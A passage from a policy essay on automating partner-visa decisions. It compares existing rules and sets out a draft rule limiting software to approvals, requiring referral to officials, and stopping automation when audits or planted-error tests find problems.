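Only the ETIAS approach bans all automatic refusals. Finland's rules go furthest in separating the assessment of a relationship from that of income, because an official can assess the relationship and leave the income to software. Canada's questionnaire could permit or forbid both automatic approvals and automatic refusals, depending on the score.

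None of the laws and directives in the table guarantees that an official will notice an error such as a misread payslip. Article 14 of the AI Act comes closest by requiring that competent people can oversee the system, but it sets no minimum rate for catching errors.

### A draft rule that a department could test

A workable rule could combine Finland's separation of questions, the ETIAS ban on automatic refusals, and Green's demand for evidence. The following draft for partner visas uses illustrative numbers, and a legislature or independent regulator should set the real ones.

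1. **What software may do.** It may find that a couple meet the income requirement. It may also grant an extension if an official previously found the relationship genuine, the couple still live together, and they meet every other requirement. It may not refuse an application or decide for the first time whether a relationship is genuine. The department must publish this list and may not extend it because of a backlog.

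2. **When it must refer a case.** An official must take over if the couple appear to fail a requirement, two records conflict, the software can't read a document, or the case is unlike those in its tests. The same applies if the couple claim an exemption, raise a human rights issue or ask for an official.

3. **What the official must see.** The official must have the original documents, the couple's own explanation, the text of any rule they appear to fail, and the source of each figure. The official records a provisional view before seeing any score or generated summary. They must have time and authority to request more evidence, and a way to correct the underlying record.

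4. **What the department must log.** The log must contain the inputs, the version of the software, its output, the reason for referral, everything the official saw, both the provisional and final views, and the reasons. The department keeps it until the time for appeals has passed and any appeal has ended. The couple can see their own entries unless a court or regulator approves a specific restriction.

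5. **When automation stops.** Independent reviewers recheck 400 random automatic grants every quarter, using fresh evidence where possible. Automatic grants stop if 19 or more were wrong. They also stop if officials correct fewer than 80 of 100 planted errors in test files, if logs are missing, or if a change in the law or software makes the earlier tests out of date. Officials take over until the department fixes the problem and passes a new test.

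The limit of 19 errors would work reasonably well. If 3% of automatic grants were wrong, as in the earlier invented batch of 700, the check would stop the system by chance in only three or four quarters out of 100. If 6% were wrong, it would stop the system about 88% of the time. A smaller sample would cost less but miss more problems.

Similarly, in the test of officials, a group that catches 90% of errors would almost always pass, while one that catches 70% would pass only about 2% of the time. The files must be copies, so that a planted figure of £2,950 can't cause a real refusal. They should also include subtle errors and correct cases, because officials could otherwise pass by questioning every figure.

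Logging both views would show the department how often a summary changed an official's mind. The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), a consultation draft, similarly proposed that departments document complaints, unexpected effects and human overrides, and use the findings to correct problems. The draft rule discussed here would also record agreement.

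The rule would still leave some wrongful refusals undiscovered, so reviewers should also recheck a separate random sample of refusals, including some that applicants did not appeal. When reviewers cannot tell whether a marriage was genuine, they should record that instead of forcing a yes or no.

Stopping automatic grants would lengthen the queue, which would tempt ministers to raise the error limit just when the check had found a problem. The department should therefore need published evidence and the regulator's approval to change any number in the rule. It should also keep enough trained officials to handle extensions during a suspension, because otherwise it couldn't realistically switch the software off.
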